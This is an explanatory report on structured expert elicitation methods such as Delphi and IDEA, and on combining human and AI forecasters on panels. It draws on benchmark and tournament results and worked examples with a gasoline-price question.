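# Forecasting panels of people and AI models: lessons from structured expert elicitation

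## What structured expert elicitation is, and where AI forecasters stand

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for drawing numerical judgments from experts and combining them. Governments, companies and scientists use it when they have little data but still need a number, such as the date of a new technology or the probability of a war. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, developed the best-known version, Delphi, in the 1950s. Later versions differ in many details but share its aim of using what the whole group knows without letting people who are loud, senior or first to speak decide the result.

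Until recently, the members of such panels were all people. In 2026, some AI systems forecast about as well as skilled human forecasters, and an organisation can now include one on a panel with its experts. A hybrid panel is a forecasting group with at least one person and at least one AI model. It has the same problems as any committee, plus two further risks. People may copy the model because it is usually right, or the model may abandon a good forecast because the people disagree with it.

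### How a committee distorts a forecast

Suppose that in March 2026 five analysts meet to forecast whether the average US price of regular gasoline for April will exceed $4.00 a gallon. (This question is adapted from the Spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments for people and programs. The original asked for the April price itself.) The analysts arrive with private probabilities of 30%, 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%, so the median is 55%.

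The analyst at 30% happens to speak first. The others then work from that number, and the one who came in thinking 65% says 50%. Another analyst, who knows refineries, spends most of the hour talking about them. Towards the end, the chair asks whether everyone can live with 40%, and they all agree. The analyst at 80% has been following tanker traffic and has seen something the others have not, but he keeps it to himself because the group is settling on 40%. The actual April price was $4.103.

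Four terms describe what happened, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Anchoring is staying too close to a number seen before making one's own estimate, whether or not one respects its source. Dominance is one member moving the panel further than that member's accuracy warrants, as the refinery expert did by talking so much. Conformity is moving towards other people's answers because they hold them, rather than because of their evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his confederates had all given the same wrong answer aloud. The subjects repeated the wrong answer in about a third of those trials, although people judging alone hardly ever missed.

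Finally, deference is giving up one's own information in favour of another's answer without a good reason. The analyst with the tanker data did this when he assumed that the others must know better. Deference looks like conformity, but it doesn't require a group, since a forecaster can defer to a single person or AI model with a good reputation.

Members can still be right to change their minds. If the fifth analyst had described the tankers and the others had then gone up to 70%, the committee would have worked as intended. But the minutes would show a revised number whether or not the analyst had mentioned the tankers. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to record what each member thought before hearing anyone else. Nearly all the procedures below include this record, called the first-round estimate.

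### Delphi and its three features

RAND's early studies of expert opinion mostly concerned better statistics for combining individual answers. According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds of questions in 1953, giving the group a controlled summary of its answers between rounds. They published their account a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), which describes a series of questionnaires on strategic bombing, interspersed with opinion feedback.

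The reasoning behind the design is clearest in a short conference paper. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three faults of committees. The member who talks most tends to determine the group's opinion, and the studies he drew on found no significant correlation between that kind of influence and competence. Much of what people say in meetings is noise, meaning irrelevant or redundant material. And groups put a premium on compromise. He then matched a feature of Delphi to each fault:

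- Anonymity works against the dominant individual. Members answer privately, usually in writing, and nobody learns whose answer is whose.
- Controlled feedback cuts the noise. A facilitator, the person or system that runs the rounds, passes on a summary of estimates and reasons and leaves out the rest.
- A statistical group answer relieves the pressure to agree. The panel's result is a computed figure, typically the median of the last round, so members can finish the exercise still far apart, and they normally do.

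In a typical exercise, the first questionnaire collects only numbers. The facilitator returns the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) and invites revisions. Members who remain well outside that range must give their reasons. The facilitator summarises these, collects counter-arguments and asks for new estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four questionnaires in all. For the gasoline panel, the middle half runs from 40% to 65%. The analyst who kept quiet in the meeting because his estimate was an outlier is at 80%, so he now has to write down what he knows about tankers.

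The median is always at least as close to the true value as at least half of the members' answers are. If the truth is above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far off, and those answers make up at least half of the total. The guarantee is weak, and Dalkey called it a near-tautology. He added another that advocates of group judgment tend to forget, which is that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. If all five analysts rely on the same bad price forecast, the median will reflect that error.

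The first evidence on the procedure was encouraging about the anonymous answers and less clear about the feedback. Dalkey reports an experiment with twenty almanac-type questions, whose answers the experimenters could look up. Between rounds, 23 people received feedback, while a control group of 11 received none and just answered again. Except on two questions, the control group converged about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were as accurate. A good part of the gain may therefore come from thinking about the questions again. Feedback did have some effect. The middle half of the second-round answers fell inside the middle half of the first-round answers on all twenty questions with feedback, but on only thirteen without it.

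In the summer of 1967, Dalkey compared Delphi questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered some questions by Delphi and others in discussions where they rotated the leader, listed the relevant facts on a blackboard and made several estimates by different methods. Dalkey had expected discussion to produce better answers, since people can share far more information face to face. The questionnaires did slightly better, though the difference was statistically significant on only one measure. He concluded that the median of anonymous guesses made before any discussion would have been more accurate than the consensus the groups reached. Ten students is a very small sample, but RAND's much larger experiments in 1968 had similar results.

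Dalkey's list of faults omits anchoring, which Delphi only partly prevents. Panel members make their first-round estimates before seeing any numbers, but from the second round on they have all seen the group median, and some of the convergence that Delphi reliably produces may be anchoring on it. Anonymity also protects only partly against deference, because it fails once members can guess who wrote what.

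### Other procedures

Four later designs differ in how much members interact. In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, members meet in one room but begin in silence. The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with four steps (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) that adds discussion between two private estimates. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework of Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, aims for a full probability distribution that the group can support. Roger Cooke's classical model removes almost all interaction and relies on testing the experts.

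| Procedure | Who sees what | Do members talk? | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Everyone sees an unattributed summary of estimates and reasons after each round | No; they write, through the facilitator | Median (or other statistic) of the final round |
| Nominal group technique | Members write alone first, then everyone sees all the contributions | Yes, in turn, mainly to clarify | Private votes, rankings or estimates, which the facilitator pools |
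| IDEA | After a private first estimate, everyone sees all estimates, without names, and the reasons | Yes, in a facilitated discussion | Average of private second estimates, usually with equal weights |
| SHELF | After private judgments, the group sees each member's judgments | Yes, at length, with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution, the one a rational impartial observer might hold after hearing the debate |
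| Cooke's classical model | Members do not see one another's estimates | Little; perhaps a briefing on the questions | Weighted average, with weights from test questions whose answers the analyst knows |

The methods in the table disagree about how interaction affects experts' judgment. Cooke's model treats interaction mostly as a source of contamination, SHELF treats it as the way to reach the best judgment, and Delphi and IDEA fall between them. An AI member changes the options, because a facilitator can run the same model many times, either hiding everything the people write or showing it all, which nobody can do with a human expert.

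### Scoring a forecast

Arguments about which procedure or which forecaster is better come down to scores. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given on question i and oᵢ the outcome. Lower scores are better. The price of gasoline did exceed $4.00, so the analysts' private median of 55% scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. The 40% they agreed on scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

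Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over questions. For the same median it is −ln(0.55) ≈ 0.60, and for the committee's 40% it is 0.92. Lower is again better. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an analyst had said 5%, the Brier score would have been 0.90 and the log loss 3.00. At 1% the Brier score rises only to 0.98, while the log loss rises to 4.61, and at 0% the log loss is infinite. An organisation that fears being certain and wrong will therefore prefer log loss.

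A single question reveals little about a forecaster's skill, and good forecasters tend to have similar scores over a set of questions. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.086 for the superforecasters on sixteen races and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won a still uncounted race in Alaska. In Iowa, only the superforecasters favored the eventual winner, but they gave him 52% and the market gave him 43%, which made their scores 0.23 and 0.32 on one question out of sixteen.

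### AI systems on ForecastBench

The idea of a superforecaster comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts, found them barely better than chance, and later identified a small group of people who were good at forecasting (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison between superforecasters and AI.

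ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the questions either come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus ("market questions") or are generated automatically from statistical series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts ("dataset questions"). The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The published scores fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier).

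In October 2026 Harford reported that the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. By the formula, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford explains it more intuitively as the score of someone who gives a 68.9% chance to every event that happens and a 31.1% chance to every event that doesn't. The best human and AI forecasters are therefore both considerably closer to guesswork than to certainty.

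Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the current rate. It projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity came in July, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a superforecaster lead at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16, closer to the usual threshold for a significant difference but still short of it. On market questions,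 where judgment about one-off events counts for more, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The AI forecasters that reached parity are systems that combine several models. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, filters it, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model review the reasoning before it gives a final forecast. A language model used on its own is a weaker forecaster, though perhaps not for long. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind specialised ones.

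### The objection to the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment disputed the July announcement at once. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally argue in teams and revise as news comes in, and earlier randomised trials had found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute concedes the main fact. It says the comparison rests on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and the first superforecaster sample shares no questions with the latest models.

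Superforecasters have probably not become much better since 2024, so the age of the baseline matters less than the adjustment used to compare scores across the two sets of questions. If that adjustment overstates the difficulty of the 2026 questions, the AI systems' scores will be too high, and with scores of 68.8 and 68.9, even a slight error is enough to reverse the order. Even if the adjustment is accurate, the baseline doesn't show what a team can do. The 2024 figure is the median of many separate forecasts, so it has the benefit of statistical aggregation but involves no discussion, and a panel that discusses its forecasts might do better.

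Two further complaints concern the questions. Good Judgment says that many market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions because a sports database settles them. But some record eventually settles almost any question with a clear answer, and that record does not exist when the forecaster has to answer. The more serious complaint is that AI systems on ForecastBench may see the market's current price. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. A system that repeats the market price will score well but add nothing to a panel whose members can look up the price themselves. In an August forum post, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster on the benchmark had beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's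 system and the superforecasters' median came close.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' forecast stood at 100%, while the AI system's dipped below 90%. The test covers only a handful of decisions on one subject, and Good Judgment chose the example, but it shows what copying the market would look like in practice.

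A new human baseline would settle part of this. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford said in mid-October that the human forecasts were still to come, and no results had appeared by early December. ForecastBench's latest finding is therefore still the one from July, which uses the 2024 baseline.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

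Better evidence on the disputed point comes from tournaments where people and machines answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, with a team of ten bots (automated forecasting systems). It selects the bots by their performance on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The professionals have three days for each question, can see one another's forecasts and can discuss them in comments. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

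The score for a question that resolves Yes is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability). It is a relative of log loss, and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | Did the professionals win with statistical significance? |
|---|---|---|
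| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent lower. The summer p-value was 0.935, so there is no evidence that either side was ahead. A modest difference is still possible, since the 95% interval in spring, with 99 shared questions, ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

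These professionals could talk and update their forecasts, which answers much of Good Judgment's objection. In July the company pointed to Metaculus, where it said professionals still led by a large margin. That was true until the middle of 2025, but not in the spring result. The tournament's questions all resolve within months, so it doesn't test forecasts for 2035.

The tie also applies only to a selected team of bots, not to AI forecasters in general. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Among individual forecasters, Wilson found that professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. An organisation that picks one bot for its panel may not get the accuracy of the ten best bots combined.

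Results from other contests are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He notes that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. He works with one of the companies that build such systems, and he warns that these results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He attributes the systems' performance mostly to the amount of research they can do. A system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He has also seen such systems misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters make.

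AI forecasters match top human forecasters less closely on less ordinary questions. Alexander, who talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that they still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?" The best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the progress of AI itself, year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. A panel that averaged the human and AI forecasts would have been just as wrong, because both groups had made the same mistake.

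## Choosing the model's role on the panel

An organisation that adds an AI model to a forecasting panel has to decide who will see the model's forecast, and when. That decision largely determines whether the people can copy the model's forecast and whether the model can adjust its forecast towards theirs. Organisations often don't make this decision deliberately. For example, one may set up a careful anonymous panel and learn afterwards that every member privately asked the same chatbot.

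### Four roles

This example returns to the gasoline panel, with its private estimates of 30%, 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%, and adds a model that puts the probability at 75%.

As an adviser, the model answers each analyst's questions separately, and the analysts then give their own estimates. Influence runs mainly from the model to the analysts, and the main risks are anchoring and deference. The model's own estimate isn't counted, but it can still change the panel's result a lot. If every analyst moves halfway towards the model's 75%, the median rises from 55% to 65%, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 50 points to 25. The panel then looks more united, although no analyst has learned anything from a colleague. If the model is badly wrong, all five analysts have moved towards the same mistake.

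As a panel member, the model gives an estimate that counts the same as anyone else's and sees the group's answers between rounds. Adding a sixth estimate of 75% raises the median only to 60%. But people who can tell which answer is the model's may conform to it in the next round, or the model may drift towards the majority, in which case its second estimate would add little to what the people already thought.

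When the model acts as a critic, it gives arguments but no number, so the analysts have no figure from it to anchor on. It might point out, for example, that none of them has considered a release of oil from the government's reserve. The model can still influence their forecasts. If it gives five arguments for a price rise and one against, it is in effect forecasting a rise. A model that writes fluently and at length can also dominate the discussion, much as the refinery expert did.

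As an independent forecaster, the model works from the question alone, and nobody sees its answer until everyone has finished. The facilitator then combines the numbers by a rule fixed in advance. If the rule gives equal weight to the model and to the people's median, the result is 65%, the same as when the analysts consulted the model. But here the organisation chose the weight and can change it, whereas when the model is an adviser, each analyst sets the weight privately, usually without recording it. The drawback of independence is that the model doesn't get the tanker information from the analyst who follows it, and the analysts don't see the model's reasons.

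### People and AI on average

Most of the experimental evidence concerns AI as an adviser to people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

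It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design and the same kind of participants for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
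|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The hotel result is unsurprising, since people who follow a better judge only some of the time can easily end up more accurate than they would be alone but less accurate than the judge.

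In 2026, the best AI systems match superforecasters, and most organisations' experts are not superforecasters. Many panels advised by such a system are therefore probably in the same position as in the hotel-review case, where people do better with the AI's advice but the AI would do better alone. In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, so having the AI explain its reasoning is not an obvious remedy.

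But the experiments were very different from forecasting panels. About 85% of the results come from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant.

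### An assistant that gave bad advice

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested a model as an adviser on actual forecasts. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

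When the researchers asked the two assistants directly for the migrant figure, the overconfident one overshot by 471% and the good one by 20%. Yet compared with the control group, participants' average error was 28% lower with the overconfident assistant and 24% lower with the good one, a difference that was not significant.

Much of this comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant gave much larger figures and so came closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant cut the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference was significant. The researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing the data, but the reason for it is sensible.

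Even so, people with a deliberately bad adviser did better than the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers with a capable model may have made participants deliberate more. The experiment can't confirm this, because the control model was both weaker than the others and refused to forecast. Every group used AI, so the experiment also doesn't show that having an assistant is better than having none. It doesn't test the critic role either, since a critic should be a strong model that withholds its forecast. The closest to such a test is a side arm of ten teams with a "Socratic" model in a Berkeley pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026).

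The results for group medians are more worrying for a panel, which usually reports a median. Without the hash-rate question, the median's average error was 0.15 in the control group (in units of that group's standard deviation), 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant therefore improved individual forecasts but nearly doubled the median's error. A plausible reason is that individual errors partly cancel in a median, while an error that everybody takes from the same assistant doesn't. With the hash-rate question included, the group with the bad assistant had the most accurate median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. But in 2021 Fügener and colleagues had also found that AI advice improved individual accuracy and could harm the crowd's.

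GPT-4-Turbo is three years old and had no internet access in this experiment. Current systems give much better advice, so individuals should gain more from it. Their forecasts would still share an error, though a smaller one.

### Markets with people and trading programs

Fewer published panels let AI members contribute their own judgments. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that took the form of a prediction market. Traders bought and sold contracts on whether a published finding would hold up when other scientists repeated the study, and the final price served as the probability. Ninety-seven of the traders were researchers in the relevant field. The others were simple programs that used 41 features of each paper and were trained on 402 earlier replications. People and programs could all see the price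 and react to it, so each group influenced the other.

The markets covered five findings in each of six fields. The table shows the average distance between the final price and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. A price of 50 cents on every finding would score 0.5.

| Field | People only | People and programs | Programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
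| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | not run | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | not run | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | not run | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Mixed markets did not consistently match or beat people-only markets in Chakravorti and colleagues' figures, although the paper concludes that they consistently matched or beat the alternatives. Across the three fields that had all three kinds of market, the average error was 0.443 for people only, 0.453 for mixed markets and 0.484 for programs only. People did clearly better without the programs in psychology and clearly worse in sociology, but nearly all of the sociology gap comes from a single finding that replicated, which the people-only market priced at 23 cents and the mixed market at 77.

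The programs were also poor forecasters. They priced all thirty findings between 61 and 76 cents, in effect predicting that every one would replicate, but only seventeen did. Each program had $500, while each person had $25 per market. The markets ran in April 2023 and the programs were not language models, so the study is useful mostly as a warning that a weak member with a lot of money can pull a panel's forecast away from what its experts know.

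*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review in *Decision Analysis*, covers a wider literature and is more positive. It finds that combining people and machines often improves accuracy, across various settings and methods. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how to keep people's trust in line with a model's accuracy, handle correlated errors, and get people and models to learn from each other over time. Its judgment that AI does worse than people on complex questions with little data is out of date after the 2026 tournaments, at least for questions that resolve within months.

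### If the model is as good as the best people, why keep people?

An organisation could publish the model's forecast alone and save its experts weeks of work. The history of chess lends this option some support. Schoenegger and colleagues note that a human player could still make the difference to a human–machine team between about 1994 and 2004, but after that the machines were far stronger. They accept that the benefit of involving people in forecasting may prove just as temporary. Defenders of the panel have four replies, some much better supported by evidence than others.

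A forecaster who is less accurate than another can still improve the average if the two make their large errors on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. The people gave them probabilities of 90% and 60%, and the model gave them 50% and 90%. The people's Brier score is 0.085 and the model's is 0.130, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% and 75%, which scores 0.076, better than either alone.

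Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found this effect on 4,974 past questions with known answers. They added forecasts from four fairly weak language models, which had no internet search, to existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. After calibration, the best of the four models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining all the sources still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. A separate test on 1,173 later questions also showed an improvement, but its interval included zero.

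The gain depended on what the other forecast already contained. It was close to zero on Polymarket and about twelve times as large on INFER, a forecasting site with a smaller crowd. The models got a combined weight of about 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and about 0.03 in those with the most. When Tiwari and colleagues showed them the existing forecast first, the value the models could add fell by roughly half, which is the best direct evidence for the independent role.

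All of this concerns adding a weak model to good human forecasts, whereas the objection is about adding people to a good model. The arithmetic is the same either way, but it requires that people's errors differ from the model's, and on some subjects they don't. People and models both underestimated AI progress, for example. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. Tiwari and colleagues list it among the systems that gained from being combined with market or human forecasts. In a closer parallel from medicine, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems because the two make systematically different errors (Max Planck Society, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). Adding doctors to a group of AI models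 helped, and so did adding AI models to a group of doctors. A diagnosis is not a forecast, but forecasting researchers would need to run the same comparison.

**Private information.** An expert may know things that no model can find, like the analyst with the tanker data. ForecastBench and Metaculus hardly test this because their questions are about public events. The nearest evidence is *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research. It covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that superforecasters added about ten times as much information to market prices as language models did. But only one round had human forecasts, and the superforecasters also used public sources.

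If the analyst can write down what he knows, somebody can give it to the model, and the organisation then needs him as an informant rather than a forecaster. It still needs him as a forecaster only if the information is too confidential to share with the model or too hard to put into words.

**Accountability.** Vaccaro and colleagues mention that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. That is a reason to make a person accountable for the forecast, but it doesn't follow that the person should change the number. An organisation that does want people to make the final decision can limit the harm to accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a model judge a question separately, and a second person decides only if the two disagree. On data that included geopolitical forecasts, this procedure beat majority votes by people alone.

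Using a human tiebreaker can reduce accuracy when the model is much better than the people. Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure is then right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a vote among three people. If the model is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right only 86.8% of the time, so the organisation would do better to use the model alone.

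**Unfamiliar questions.** A model's record covers the kinds of question in its tests, but organisations often ask other kinds. Many are causal, such as whether a new tariff would raise unemployment. Alexander explains why even a good conditional forecast may not answer them. Weak economies might lead governments to impose tariffs, so unemployment could be high in those years even if the tariffs didn't raise it. Nobody can replay history to check, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing models on a strategy game, *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

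Until such results arrive, there is good reason to distrust a model on these questions, but the case for trusting people instead is weaker. The institute's researchers put top superforecasters ahead of AI here, but they would not guess whether AI was better or worse than an average smart person, and a typical panel is closer to average smart people than to top superforecasters.

Together, the replies support keeping people whose errors differ from the model's. Each organisation has to check whether its own experts qualify, which takes a record of separate estimates on questions that have since resolved. As a guide to how many questions are needed, the method that Tiwari and colleagues used gave the models no weight until 150 had resolved. An organisation without such a record can start one by collecting independent forecasts. The table covers the common situations, and where the last column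 says "inference", nobody has tested the recommendation on a forecasting panel.

| Situation | Role for the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People are clearly more accurate | Independent forecast with a small weight. An adviser is also reasonable if people record their own estimates first. | Tiwari and colleagues; the gains in Vaccaro and colleagues where people were better |
| Accuracy is similar and errors differ | Independent forecast, combined at the end | Inference from Tiwari and colleagues and from medical diagnosis |
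| Accuracy is similar and each side has information the other lacks | Panel member, after private first-round estimates | Inference; the replication markets gave mixed results |
| The model is clearly more accurate, but people's estimates have improved on it in the past | Independent forecast with most of the weight | Inference from medical diagnosis |
| The model is clearly more accurate and people's estimates add nothing | Model alone, with a named person answerable for the decision | The losses in Vaccaro and colleagues where AI was better |
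| The model mostly repeats a market price | People alone, with the price in front of them | The Vaticinus analysis, which has one round of human data |
| The deciding information is too confidential for the model | People alone, or with a critic that sees only public material | Inference |
| The question is causal, conditional or otherwise unlike anything in the model's record | Critic, plus an independent forecast reported beside the people's and not merged with it | Inference from Alexander's account; nobody has properly tested the critic role |

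## Collecting people's estimates before they see the model's

On a hybrid panel, people should record their first-round estimates before they see the model's forecast or one another's estimates. The analyst with the tanker data would write down 80% and his reasons before learning that the model's forecast was 75%.

### The procedure

The steps are those that open the IDEA protocol, with the model added at the end:

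1. The facilitator writes the question and its resolution rule, which fixes exactly what will count as the answer. For the gasoline question, the rule names the organisation whose price counts, the grade of gasoline and the month, and says what happens if the organisation later revises its figure.
2. Each member investigates alone.
3. Each member sends the facilitator a private estimate with reasons, and the facilitator stores it where nobody can change it.
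4. The facilitator reveals the model's forecast, its reasons or both.

Even carefully written resolution rules can fail. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, put 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef to 76 participants. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous and drew widely scattered answers. Nobody could score a question about stranded turtles, because the method of counting them changed during the study. On a hybrid panel, an ambiguous question can also make people and models appear to disagree. If the analysts forecast the average price for April and the model forecasts the price on 30 April, their numbers can differ even if both have the same information.

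Investigating alone is harder than it used to be. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default. An analyst who looks up fuel prices may therefore read a model's opinion without asking for it. If all five analysts do so, their private estimates share a source. A facilitator can't easily prevent this, but can ask members not to request forecasts from a chatbot and to list any AI tools they used.

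A facilitator who wants to know which members are unsure should also ask for estimates before showing the model's answer. In one experiment from the same paper, participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%.

Written reasons help the facilitator interpret the numbers. One participant in the reef study entered 60 for the density of starfish, then corrected it to 0.6 when the estimates came back for discussion. A reason such as "about the same as last year" would have exposed the mistake at once.

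### Asking for a range before a best guess

For quantities, IDEA uses four questions in a fixed order. An analyst forecasting the April gasoline price might answer them like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value? | $3.65 |
| What is the highest plausible value? | $4.40 |
| What is your best guess? | $3.95 |
| How confident are you that the true value lies in your range? | 60% |

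The order is meant to reduce anchoring. Someone who starts with a best guess of $3.95 may just add and subtract a few cents to get a range. Starting with the extremes forces them to think about what could make gasoline unusually cheap or expensive, and they may then choose a better central figure.

The last question is aimed at overconfidence. When researchers ask for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the truth, people tend to give one that is much too narrow. IDEA lets them choose the range and then say how much they trust it. The facilitator rescales all the ranges to the same confidence level so that members can compare them:

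rescaled lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)

The upper limit works the same way, so the analyst's 60% range of $3.65 to $4.40 becomes an 80% range of $3.55 to $4.55. Hemming and colleagues tell participants to change the rescaled range in the next round if it doesn't match what they believe.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the format on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists in three small studies. In the pooled results, the experts' nominal 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than experts in earlier studies. Two of the studies compared the four questions with a version in which the researchers set the confidence level, and the four questions reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations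 more (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18).

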